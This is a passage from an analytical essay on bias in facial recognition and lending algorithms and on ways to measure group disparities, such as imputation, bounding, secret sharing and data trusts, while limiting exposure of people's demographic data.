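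A strict threshold may also be less safe than it appears from the table. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database. Even if none produced an error, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.08% (3/*n* for *n* independent searches). The test database held about 180,000 photographs, whereas the police can search about 19 million, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the results. If false matches grow in proportion to the number of photographs, a rate of 0.08% in the test would become about 8% in a real search.

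The police could also use a newer program. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that they were running a version from 2020, which its maker had since updated several times. The Home Office has now bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on that program reports that it can be highly accurate at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between groups. This is good evidence that developers can reduce the error gap. But Idemia had to train its program on people's photographs, so a police force that buys a better algorithm may be leaving the data collection to its supplier.

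### Two attempts to gather more faces

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces to help researchers make facial recognition fairer. The dataset contained about a million photographs, with measurements of each face and estimates of age, sex and skin colour. The photographs came from Flickr, where photographers had shared them under licences that allowed copying. That March, NBC News reported that IBM had used the pictures without telling the photographers or the people in them.

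A copyright licence comes from the photographer, so it doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed to anything. Few photographers would have expected anyone to measure the faces. IBM offered to remove photographs on request, but NBC found that getting one removed was almost impossible, partly because people had no easy way to check whether they were in the dataset. Removal also didn't affect copies that other researchers had already downloaded. People in Illinois sued under a state law that requires companies to get written consent before they collect face measurements. In 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, saying it opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

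Google's contractors asked people for permission to scan their faces, but apparently misled them. Google wanted its Pixel 4 phone to recognise owners of every skin tone, so workers hired through the staffing company Randstad offered people $5 gift cards for face scans. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported that managers had told these workers to look for people with darker skin, to describe the scan as a "selfie game" and to hurry people past the consent form. Some workers said a team had gone to Atlanta to approach homeless people, who were thought less likely to talk to the press. Google suspended the project and began an investigation.

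People who think they are playing a game have not agreed to a face scan, however badly they need the money. The benefits also went to other people, since few of those sleeping rough in Atlanta were likely to buy an $800 phone.

Google's purpose was easier to defend than its methods. A phone that fails to recognise dark-skinned owners locks them out, and one that confuses them with strangers is less secure. The owner also decides whether to switch the feature on. If the contractors had explained the project, paid properly and recruited likely customers, few objections would have remained. Better consent would have resolved fewer of the objections to IBM's dataset, because other organisations could use it to improve any facial recognition system, including those that police buy.

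### The argument for refusing to help

The programmer Nabil Hassein objected to this kind of inclusion before *Gender Shades* came out. In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017), he argued that US police and prisons already treat Black people unjustly, and that software that recognises Black faces better makes this easier. He concluded that Black people have no reason to help improve the software and should work to limit the power of the police instead. The writer Zoé Samudzi similarly argued in *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep It That Way* (2019) that it is not progress for Black people to become as visible as everyone else to software that the authorities will use against them.

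Hassein and Samudzi's objection goes further than Cooper's, which is about burdens, because they deny that better police software is a benefit. They think improving it would be a mistake even if everyone photographed had consented and been paid well.

The British figures illustrate their point. Suppose 1,000 Black people whose photographs are in the police database attend a peaceful protest, and the police run pictures of them through the program at the strict threshold of 0.90. At the measured rate, it would identify about 869 of them. If it recognised Black people as well as it recognises Asian people, it would identify 979. The program would be fairer by the usual measures, and the police could name another 110 people who had done nothing wrong. Police in London have already used live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, in an operation to police a protest,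 according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*.

Buolamwini and Gebru pointed out that a group can be rare in test sets and still be a frequent target of police searches, and that US police face databases already included at least 117 million people. They wanted outsiders to monitor both the systems' accuracy and how the police use them.

The main reply to Hassein and Samudzi is that false matches also hurt Black people. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. A program had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a video of someone stealing watches. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the US after false matches, and most of those arrested were Black.

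A program that is bad at recognizing Black faces may still find the Black people it is searching for and falsely match others as well, whereas Samudzi's title assumes that it will fail to find them. At a threshold of 0.80, the British program found Black people who were in the database 99.2% of the time, slightly more often than White people (98.7%), and it also produced far more false matches for Black people. At that setting, its bias put innocent Black people at risk without helping guilty ones avoid detection.

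Opponents of facial recognition can answer that the police would make no false matches if they stopped using it. One such opponent, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (2025) that the technology is too dangerous for the police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not".

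A ban would have drawbacks too. The UK government's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), says the police also use the technology to identify missing people and the dead. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits it with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year. Without it, the police would rely more on officers and witnesses to recognise faces, and they have biases too and are not very reliable. Policing Insight cites two standard tests in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, with error rates of up to 32.5% and 34%.

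Hassein and Samudzi's argument therefore seems strongest as a reason not to donate images of one's face or to let the police extend the technology to new uses. It is weaker as a reason to leave a known bias in a program that the police will keep using anyway, since someone who wants a ban can still want the police to raise the threshold in the meantime.

### Harm from errors and harm from use

Facial recognition can harm people by matching the wrong person, or by correctly identifying someone the police had no good reason to look for. More data can help only with the first problem.

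| Problem | Can more face data help? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The program lists the wrong person | Yes, if a lack of data is the cause | A stricter threshold or a newer program |
| An officer accepts a wrong match | Only by making wrong matches rarer | Training, and a rule that requires other evidence |
| Police run more searches for one group | No | Limits on when police may search |
| Police correctly identify a peaceful protester | No, greater accuracy makes this worse | Legal limits or a ban |

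Williams was a victim of careless police work as well as a false match. A detective showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and the contractor picked out Williams. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face match alone. That rule protects people from the program's errors without making the program more accurate.

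The National Physical Laboratory's figures make it possible to separate the program's effect from that of police decisions. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly listed as the best match if the pictures police submit had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people they arrest.

| | Black people's share |
|---|---|
| Population of England and Wales | 4% |
| Arrests | 10% |
| Wrong best matches, no threshold | 14% |
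| Wrong best matches, threshold of 0.70 | 25% |

The difference between 4% and 10% comes from whom the police arrest, and the rest comes mainly from the program. Even if the program treated every group equally, Black people would still make up about 10% of the wrong matches, because the person wrongly matched is usually from the same group as the person in the picture. More training data can't reduce that figure. The laboratory concluded that whose pictures the police submit can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

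The shares can mislead without the totals, because the threshold makes the errors less equal but greatly reduces the number of Black people wrongly listed. With no threshold, every search for someone who isn't in the database lists a wrong person, and in about 14 of 100 such searches the best match is a Black person. With the threshold, only about 13 of the 100 searches list anyone, and in about three of them the best match is a Black person. These results come from a test database with equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one.

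British safeguards rely heavily on people. A trained operator looks at the photographs the program lists, an investigating officer checks any match, and neither may treat a match alone as evidence. APCC (2025), a statement by the elected officials who oversee the police, says that nobody knows of a case in which the bias harmed an individual, but that this was "more by luck than design". The *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says that the ICO did not hear about the bias until the week before the results came out.

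Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that the regulator has since audited five forces and found that they complied less well with data protection rules when searching stored photographs than when scanning crowds. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes how Essex Police, on its own initiative, stopped using live facial recognition after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias.

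Meanwhile, police use of live facial recognition is spreading. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it, according to POST, the UK parliament's research office. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announces plans for a law setting out when the police may use such technology, and for an independent body to enforce standards. Such a law could reduce harm from the technology's use, which better data can't do, but the size of the reduction will depend on which searches the law forbids.

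### Faces collected with consent

In November 2025 Sony AI, Sony's research arm, published a dataset meant to show that developers could test for bias without taking people's photographs from the web. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE, contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants, told them what the pictures were for, and lets them withdraw later. The participants also provided details about themselves, including their ancestry and pronouns, so nobody had to guess these from their faces.

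Each photograph cost much more than one from Flickr because Sony had to recruit and pay people around the world, check what they sent in, and keep records so that it can delete the pictures of anyone who withdraws. Sony's dataset is about a hundredth the size of IBM's.

FHIBE is designed for testing programs rather than training them, so it can reveal an error gap but can't supply the many faces that might close it. It is also small for measuring rare errors. Its 1,981 people form 1,981 × 1,980 / 2, or about 1.96 million, different pairs. A program that confuses one pair in a million should make about two mistakes when tested on all of them, which is far too few to compare groups. Participants can withdraw their photographs, but they can't control what a developer does with a program it improved after testing it on those photographs.

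The British test also needed more people than had volunteered. Its 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets, all gave informed consent. But measuring false matches required searching through photographs of many other people, so the laboratory used about 180,000 that London's police had taken of some 116,000 people in custody. People under arrest can hardly refuse to be photographed, and these people were not asked to help test software.

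The laboratory also wanted a balanced sample, with about 30,000 photographs of each sex in each of three ethnic groups. In the national figures the laboratory cites, police arrested White men 68 times as often as Black women. The sample therefore almost certainly used a much larger share of the custody photographs of Black women than of White men. Measuring the bias fairly meant drawing more heavily on the group the program treated worst, which is a small version of the burden that Cooper and Abrams describe. The burden on each person was probably slight, because the laboratory only searched old photographs and was not trying to find anyone.

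### Immigration agents' phones

US immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares the face with photographs the government already holds, many taken at border crossings. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025) criticises this repurposing because travellers had their pictures taken to enter the country, not so that agents could later identify them in the street.

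The Department of Homeland Security defends the app as a lawful way to check identity and immigration status accurately. In early 2026 it said the app uses a deliberately high threshold for a match, searches only limited immigration records and does not draw on social media. A quick and accurate check could also spare some citizens from being detained while agents work out who they are.

Critics object to both the app's errors and how it is used. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had given two different names for the same woman. According to an internal document the site had obtained earlier, people can't refuse a scan, and the government may keep the pictures for 15 years, even those of citizens. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic member of Congress, said immigration officials had told his staff that agents may trust a match over a birth certificate. If so, a high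 threshold does little to protect the few people the app misidentifies, because they may have no way to prove it wrong.

The government now plans to give similar technology to local police who help with immigration enforcement (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). Possibly more than a thousand agencies could get it, according to Cox (2026) in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*. *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (Raw Story, 2026) puts the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states and says they could search 250 million records.

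More varied training data might make the app less likely to mistake a Latino citizen for someone the government wants to deport. It would also help agents find more people who are in the country illegally. Supporters of stricter enforcement would consider that a second benefit, but Hassein and Samudzi would see it as a reason not to supply the data.

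## What is lost without group labels, and ways to measure with less exposure

Without group labels, or a way of guessing them, nobody can calculate an error gap, and discrimination can continue undetected. This is the strongest argument against leaving the labels out of the records. Researchers found the gaps in facial recognition because they had sorted the photographs by skin type, ethnicity and sex. The people whom a gap harms usually can't detect it. A creditworthy applicant in group B who is rejected can't tell whether the lender wrongly rejects 10% of such applicants or 25%.

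### Companies that can't check

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations, mainly technology companies, who tested systems for bias or knew the rules for doing so. Almost all said that missing demographic data held back their work. Their employers usually had data on people's age and sex, but outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services, few had data on race. An employee of a social media company said that people ask "Where's race?" whenever the team assesses a product.

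Privacy law accounts for some of this. European law treats race as more sensitive than age or sex, and many of the interviewees' companies followed European standards even in the US. Companies also feared that if they found a gap and had no plan to fix it, someone could use the finding against them in court, so it often seemed safer not to look. One interviewee in finance said that regulators don't enforce the ban on discrimination by sexuality, because they know how hard it is for lenders to get the data.

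Group labels can also reveal problems that have little to do with the program. In one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff found that part of the problem was a lack of Spanish-language information about the infection. They could fix that without changing the model, but they would not have known about it if the records had left out patients' languages.

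These interviewees wanted more data for their work, so they don't represent everyone with a stake in the question. Even so, some doubted their own employers would use the data only for fairness checks. Andrus and colleagues do not conclude that collecting this data should simply become easier for companies.

### Labels that arrive late or not at all

Sometimes an organisation records group labels too late to be useful. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) studied 5.3 million adult patients of US primary care practices, all of whom eventually had their race on file. It was recorded late for more than 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for over half.

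Just after the first quarter of 2018, race was available for 59% of the patients then on record. The researchers estimated racial disparities from those early data and compared them with what the complete records later showed for the same quarter. In Arkansas, the early data suggested that Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients had high blood pressure at almost the same rate, but the real difference was more than five percentage points. Nationally, the early estimates were wrong by about two points on average. For individual practices, where someone would have to act on the figures, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than ten points.

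Patients whose race was recorded late were older and sicker than the others, and slightly more likely to be White. Few of the delays seem to have come from patients' reluctance to answer. The delays varied a lot with the software a practice used, so better record-keeping might supply many of the missing labels without anyone pressing patients for them. But the study left out patients whose race was never recorded, and reluctance may matter more for them.

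An institution may also need group labels for fewer purposes than it thinks. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, simulated audits that compare several fairness fixes and recommend one. Hiding labels from the fixes changed the recommendation in 37% of cases. Repeating the audit on a different random sample, with every label present, changed it in 54%. This suggests that the recommendations were unstable even with complete labels, and that missing labels mattered less than the choice of sample. It doesn't show that an auditor can do without labels, because Tomar still used the true ones to measure the gaps and choose between the fixes. The result supports getting good labels for a test sample before trying to get them for everybody.

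### Why people withhold their ethnicity

Some people do refuse to answer, and they have reasons. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* (Quyoum, Wong and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 44 people in the UK about online health, housing and energy services. Many feared that a service would treat them worse once it knew their ethnicity, often because they had experienced racism from institutions. They also had political reasons for caution. The National Health Service once had to share patients' details with the Home Office, and in the Windrush scandal the government wrongly denied services to Black British people and deported some of them.

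Some participants chose "prefer not to say" whenever they could. Others gave deliberately vague answers, such as "Black other", or emphasised that they were British. One avoided giving a full surname. Another wondered why a credit card company would "need to know the colour of my skin". Leaving the question blank was also risky, because it might look as though the person had something to hide.

Others were willing to answer if it would help people like them. One pointed out that ethnicity data had shown higher death rates from COVID-19 among some minority groups in England. A participant whom police had stopped more than 40 times hesitated over the study's consent form, then signed it for "the greater good". Another called collecting such data "a tick-box exercise" and thought it made no difference to how anyone was treated.

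The researchers chose these 44 people out of 101 because they had talked about privacy or security in some depth, so the interviews help explain why people withhold their ethnicity but can't be used to estimate how many do. They also show why an auditor shouldn't assume that the people who answer are typical. Suppose the invented lender asks about ethnicity. It wrongly rejects 75 of the 300 good applicants in group B, and 45 of those 75 left the question blank, perhaps because people with insecure housing are both more afraid to answer and more likely to be rejected. If all 225 approved applicants answered, the auditor finds 30 wrongful rejections among 255 people, or about 12%, when the true rate is 25%. Vague answers may distort the estimate even more than blanks, because the auditor can count the blanks.

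### The risks of recording group membership

Andrus, who led the interviews with practitioners, also wrote about the dangers of giving them the group labels they asked for. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish risks to the individuals who supply these labels from risks to their communities. They think organisations should deal with both kinds of risk before collecting such data, but they don't argue that nobody should collect it.

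For an individual, the most obvious risk is a loss of privacy. Someone can use a label to discriminate against the person it describes, and in the worst case a government can use it to decide whom to detain. Refusing to disclose one's race gives only partial protection. If enough similar people disclose theirs, a program can learn patterns in their behaviour and treat someone who never disclosed anything as a member of the same group.

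Labels can also misdescribe people. An applicant might describe herself as mixed race while loan officers see her as Black. If they reject her because of this, an audit that relies on her own description won't count the rejection among those of Black applicants. But if the auditor records how others see her, she no longer decides how she is classified. People's data may also be used in ways they didn't expect. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and help choose programmes for them. In March 2020 officials were told to use it in deciding which prisoners could go home during the pandemic, although it was not designed for that purpose.

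Communities still face risks even if everyone who answers is content to share their data. A company can cite fairness to justify building a system that profiles whole groups, and people may respond by disclosing less. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. The categories can also come to seem fixed. If a report shows only that one race repays loans less often, readers may treat this as a fact about the group and overlook how lenders have treated it.

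The last risk Andrus and Villeneuve describe is that whoever holds the data decides what counts as fair. The hypothetical lender has a gap of 15 percentage points in wrongful rejections and no gap in wrongful approvals. If it alone holds the labels, it can publish only the second figure and call its system fair. Insurers did something similar when they promoted "actuarial fairness", the idea that each person should pay for their own risk, to justify charging some groups more.

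The paper mostly lists things that can happen, with examples, and doesn't estimate how likely they are. The risk to privacy is much smaller if an independent auditor holds the group labels briefly and then deletes them, but whoever chooses the measure of fairness keeps the same power over that choice unless someone else gets a say in it.

### What the law allows

Regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid US lenders to ask applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, so that loan officers can't use the answers to discriminate. Mortgage lenders, however, must ask, so that regulators can look for discrimination. If a mortgage applicant refuses to answer in a face-to-face meeting, the lender has to record race and sex based on the person's appearance or surname. Other lenders may ask to test themselves for discrimination, as long as they explain that answering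 is voluntary. Even so, the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed regarded collecting this data outside mortgage lending as almost forbidden.

US federal policy now gives companies less reason to check for gaps between groups. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, and the consumer finance regulator (CFPB) has since moved to remove such claims from its credit rules. If a lender can't be sued over a gap, measuring it carries less legal risk but also brings less benefit.

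The government has cut some demographic questions and expanded others, affecting which kinds of discrimination anyone can prove. After a January 2025 order required agencies to stop asking about gender identity, the Justice Department dropped the question from its national survey of crime victims. That makes it harder to find out whether transgender people are victims more often than others. In August 2025, though, Trump told the Education Department to collect more detailed college admissions data by race and sex to check whether colleges were still considering race.

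EU law bans organisations from processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act added an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and credit scoring. It let them use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they restricted access to it and deleted it afterwards. The July 2026 amendment extended the exception to organisations that use these systems and to AI outside the high-risk category, but kept the strict necessity test. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to examine training data for bias. For hiring and credit, these duties now begin in December 2027. Until then, the Act allows but doesn't require European lenders to look for bias. It never requires applicants to disclose their ethnicity.

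New York City already requires audits of hiring software. As Tomar describes, employers must publish results by sex, race and combinations of the two, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. But they may leave out small groups, meaning any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

### Guessing group membership

An institution that can't ask people about their race can estimate it, which researchers call imputation. US financial institutions commonly use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with how common a surname is in each racial group and adjusts for where the person lives:

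P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B. Of every 10,000 people in group B, three live in the applicant's area, compared with one of every 10,000 in group A. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group A, so the applicant has a 1.2 / 1.8 = 67% chance of belonging to group B. An auditor can then count this applicant as two-thirds of a person in group B and one-third of a person in group A:

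approval rate for group B ≈ Σ pᵢyᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that person *i* belongs to group B, and yᵢ is 1 if the lender approved the loan and 0 if it didn't.

Estimating people's group from their surnames and addresses means nobody has to disclose it, but the estimate can hide much of a real gap. For example, suppose a lender has 200 good applicants whose surnames don't indicate their group. Half live in an area where 80% of people belong to group B, and half in an area where 20% do. In both areas, the lender approves 75% of the applicants in group B and 90% of those in group A, a gap of 15 percentage points.

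| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, approved | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 |
| Group A, approved | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 |
| Everyone, approved | 78 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

The auditor sees only the last row. The estimated approval rate for group B is 0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 87% = 79.8%, and for group A it is 85.2%. The estimated gap is therefore about 5 points, when the real gap is 15. If the lender had treated everyone in the same area alike, the estimate would have been exactly right. The method works well when the gap comes from differences between neighbourhoods, but badly when a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race.

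Imputation can also overestimate how common health conditions are among minority patients, as it often did when Gosciak and colleagues filled in late records using a version that also considers first names. This version reduced the average error in the rates for each group, but it clearly improved estimates of the differences between groups for only three of the six conditions and procedures they studied.

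Critics also object on principle to guessing people's group labels, and they have pressed this objection hardest about gender. A program that guesses gender from names or faces will misgender some people, and it treats gender as something an outsider can determine. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, accept this objection but deny that it makes the resulting statistics worthless. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and a measurement valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. An illegitimate prediction can therefore still produce a valid measurement, just as a repressive state might accurately identify the people it wants to persecute despite having no right to do so.

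If a recruiter who prefers men reacts to the names on CVs, a nonbinary applicant called Emily may lose the job for the same reason as a woman called Emily. An auditor can measure this by asking recruiters which gender each name suggests, without claiming to know anyone's gender. The same audit can't show whether the recruiter discriminates against people for being transgender or nonbinary, because names don't reveal that. Dong and Wang would allow imputation only where it brings a benefit that no other reasonable method could and the auditor minimizes the harm.

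This position seems reasonable as long as the guesses are used only in the calculation. But BISG produces an estimate for each person, and an advertiser can use the same estimate to decide who sees an advert. Only a rule about what happens to the estimates separates the two uses, and somebody has to enforce it.

### Bounding the gap from separate datasets

An auditor can use published statistics to work out which gaps between groups are possible, without guessing about individuals. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, use the example of a bank that knows its applicants' savings and occupations but not their ethnicity. A census shows how many people of each ethnicity work in each occupation. Because both datasets include occupation, the auditor can work out every combination of savings, occupation and ethnicity consistent with both.

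In a simpler invented version, 500 office workers and 500 manual workers apply for loans. According to the census, 20% of office workers and 60% of manual workers belong to group B, so the auditor assumes that 100 of the office applicants and 300 of the manual applicants do too. The first lender approves 450 office workers and 300 manual workers. At one extreme, the 50 office workers and 200 manual workers it rejects all belong to group B, so 150 of the group's 400 applicants get a loan. At the other extreme, none of the rejected applicants belong to group B, so all 400 get one. The second lender decides almost entirely by occupation.

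| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Office workers approved | 450 of 500 | 490 of 500 |
| Manual workers approved | 300 of 500 | 25 of 500 |
| Possible approval rate, group B | 37.5% to 100% | 22.5% to 31.3% |
| Possible approval rate, group A | 58.3% to 100% | 65% to 70.8% |
| Possible advantage for group A | −42 to +63 points | +34 to +48 points |

The auditor can't even tell which group does better with the first lender. The second lender favours group A whatever the missing data are, and the auditor has established this without a group label for any applicant.

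The auditor could get a single figure for the first lender by assuming that it approves both groups equally often within each occupation. That gives an advantage of 12.5 points for group A. But the assumption rules out the possibility that the lender treats two manual workers differently because of their ethnicity, which may be what the auditor wants to find out.

In all 25,000 cases that Ramineni and colleagues simulated, the true value fell within the calculated range. The ranges for the difference in approval rates averaged 57 percentage points wide, so many would look like the first lender's. Results on real data were sometimes clearer. In a test on US census income data, the entire range of possible values put women's rate of favourable predictions below 80% of men's, a level that US employment regulators treat as a warning sign.

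The method has been tried only with three yes-or-no variables. It also depends on a lender's applicants resembling the census population, which they may not. It gives ranges for approval rates, but to find the gap in wrongful rejections, the auditor would also need to know how repayment varies by group, which a census doesn't record.

### Splitting each answer in two

Secure multi-party computation can help when people are willing to state their ethnicity but don't trust the lender with it. It lets two or more organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for hiring in which a trusted third party takes each applicant's answer *x* and picks a random number *r*. The third party gives the company *x* + *r* and keeps *x* − *r*.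 Neither number reveals the answer by itself, but their average does.

The table shows a simplified version for four loan applicants, where 1 means group B and 0 means group A. The lender approves the first two.

| Applicant | Answer | Random number | Lender holds | Third party holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (approved) | 1 | 40 | 41 | −39 |
| 2 (approved) | 0 | 17 | 17 | −17 |
| 3 | 1 | −25 | −24 | 26 |
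| 4 | 1 | 8 | 9 | −7 |
| Total | 3 | | 43 | −37 |

Each side adds up its own column, and they exchange only the totals. The average of 43 and −37 is 3, so three applicants belong to group B. The totals for the two approved applicants are 58 and −56, which average 1. The lender therefore approved one of the three applicants from group B, and neither side had to show the other an individual answer. A full protocol also hides the loan decisions from the third party.

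Unlike methods that add noise, this gives an exact result, which matters when a group is small. But if the two sides calculate a total for a single applicant, they learn that person's answer, so they need a minimum group size. In this version, the third party also handles each answer before splitting it, so people have to trust it not to keep a copy. An applicant's own phone could split the answer instead.

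These methods only work if people are willing to answer. In a survey by He and colleagues, 833 job seekers in Europe assessed different versions of such a scheme. When participants ranked individual features, they put risks first, such as what data the scheme collected and how it protected that data. When they chose between complete schemes, they paid more attention to benefits, such as the kind of fairness the scheme aimed for and whether they would get a gift card. They preferred having their data split over having it anonymised and encrypted, and they trusted research centres more than companies. Surprisingly, schemes that asked for more data or put it to more uses attracted more people, perhaps because they seemed more likely to achieve something.

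The survey asked about hypothetical choices, so nobody had to give a real employer their ethnicity. Quyoum and colleagues' interviews suggest that people with bad experiences of institutions would be harder to persuade. Still, the survey gives organisations a reason to explain what a fairness check is for, as well as how they will protect the data. It also means an attractive purpose could persuade people to accept more exposure than they need to.

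### A system in everyday use

LinkedIn already runs a system that combines several of these methods. Its employees describe it in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026). About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have chosen to tell the company their race or ethnicity. That is too few to test most of its products for fairness, and those who answered may not be representative of its members.

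Two teams inside LinkedIn carry out each test. One is responsible for fairness, and the other runs the product, such as a program that ranks job candidates for recruiters. The test has five steps:

1. The fairness team randomly changes some of the 6% of answers, so that nobody can be sure what any member said.
2. It estimates the chance that each member belongs to each of six racial groups, using BISG and the altered answers. It also lowers any estimate that is close to certain.
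3. Both teams encrypt the members' identities in a way that lets them match their records without seeing whose they are.
4. The product team encrypts its results. The fairness team adds them up, weighted by the racial estimates, while they are still encrypted.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals. The system then deletes all the data about individual members.

The first step uses an old survey technique called randomised response. With six groups, the system keeps a true answer with probability

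e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. The company chooses ε, and a smaller value gives more privacy. If e^ε is 5, half of the answers stay the same, and each wrong answer has a 10% chance. The fourth step relies on a form of encryption that allows addition. Someone can combine an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4 into an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers.

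Airbnb and Meta have built related systems, but both involve outside organisations. Airbnb has an outside partner estimate people's race and makes sure no record in the data is unique. Meta adds noise to the final results, whereas LinkedIn adds it to members' answers at the start.

LinkedIn's system shows that a large company can test for racial gaps without keeping a register of its members' race. The measurements still have the weaknesses of BISG. A more serious limitation is that both teams work for LinkedIn, which decides which products to test and which measure of fairness to use. Its legal staff must also approve each measurement, which helps prevent misuse but lets the company block a test that might embarrass it.

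Privacy techniques, including better encryption, limit who can see the data but don't affect what anyone does with the finding. A company can privately measure a gap between groups and then ignore it. An insurer could use the same kind of private calculation to learn that one group makes more claims, then charge its members more where the law allows.

### Data that communities control

Andrus and Villeneuve therefore look for ways to give the people in the data some power over its use. In a data cooperative, members pool their data and decide together what to do with it. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages the data for them. Either could also use encryption and choose the group categories. Some Indigenous nations in the US that ran their own data collection defined membership in their own way and rejected "blood quantum", a measure of ancestry that outsiders had imposed.

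The best-known example in speech technology comes from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand. In 2018 it asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading sentences. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It has refused to give them to large technology companies, and its licence permits only uses that benefit Māori people.

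Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, chose to work with Google to record African American English, partly because speech recognition had worked worse for Black speakers. They recorded about 600 hours in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who else may use them, beginning with other historically Black colleges. Google may use them to improve its own products.

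In both cases, people who had a stake in the result could set conditions before anyone used the data. But a licence covers only the recordings its issuer holds. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition program trained on audio from the web, including more than a thousand hours listed as Māori. Te Hiku's staff objected that OpenAI had not asked Māori people for permission. Howard also can't control every use of a Google product that has become better at understanding Black speakers. It is debatable whether a broadcaster or a university can speak for a whole people, some of whom may want stricter terms or none.

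Andrus and Villeneuve also point out that if a trust pays for data, poorer people are likely to give up more of their privacy than richer people. They add that data some members share freely can expose others who never joined, as when US immigration authorities bought phone location data to study how undocumented immigrants move.

A trust could hold the ethnicity of the invented lender's applicants from group B and release only error rates. It could also require the lender to publish its wrongful rejections as well as its wrongful approvals. The lender has little reason to agree to these terms voluntarily, and Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that many companies will deal with these organisations until the law or public pressure makes them.
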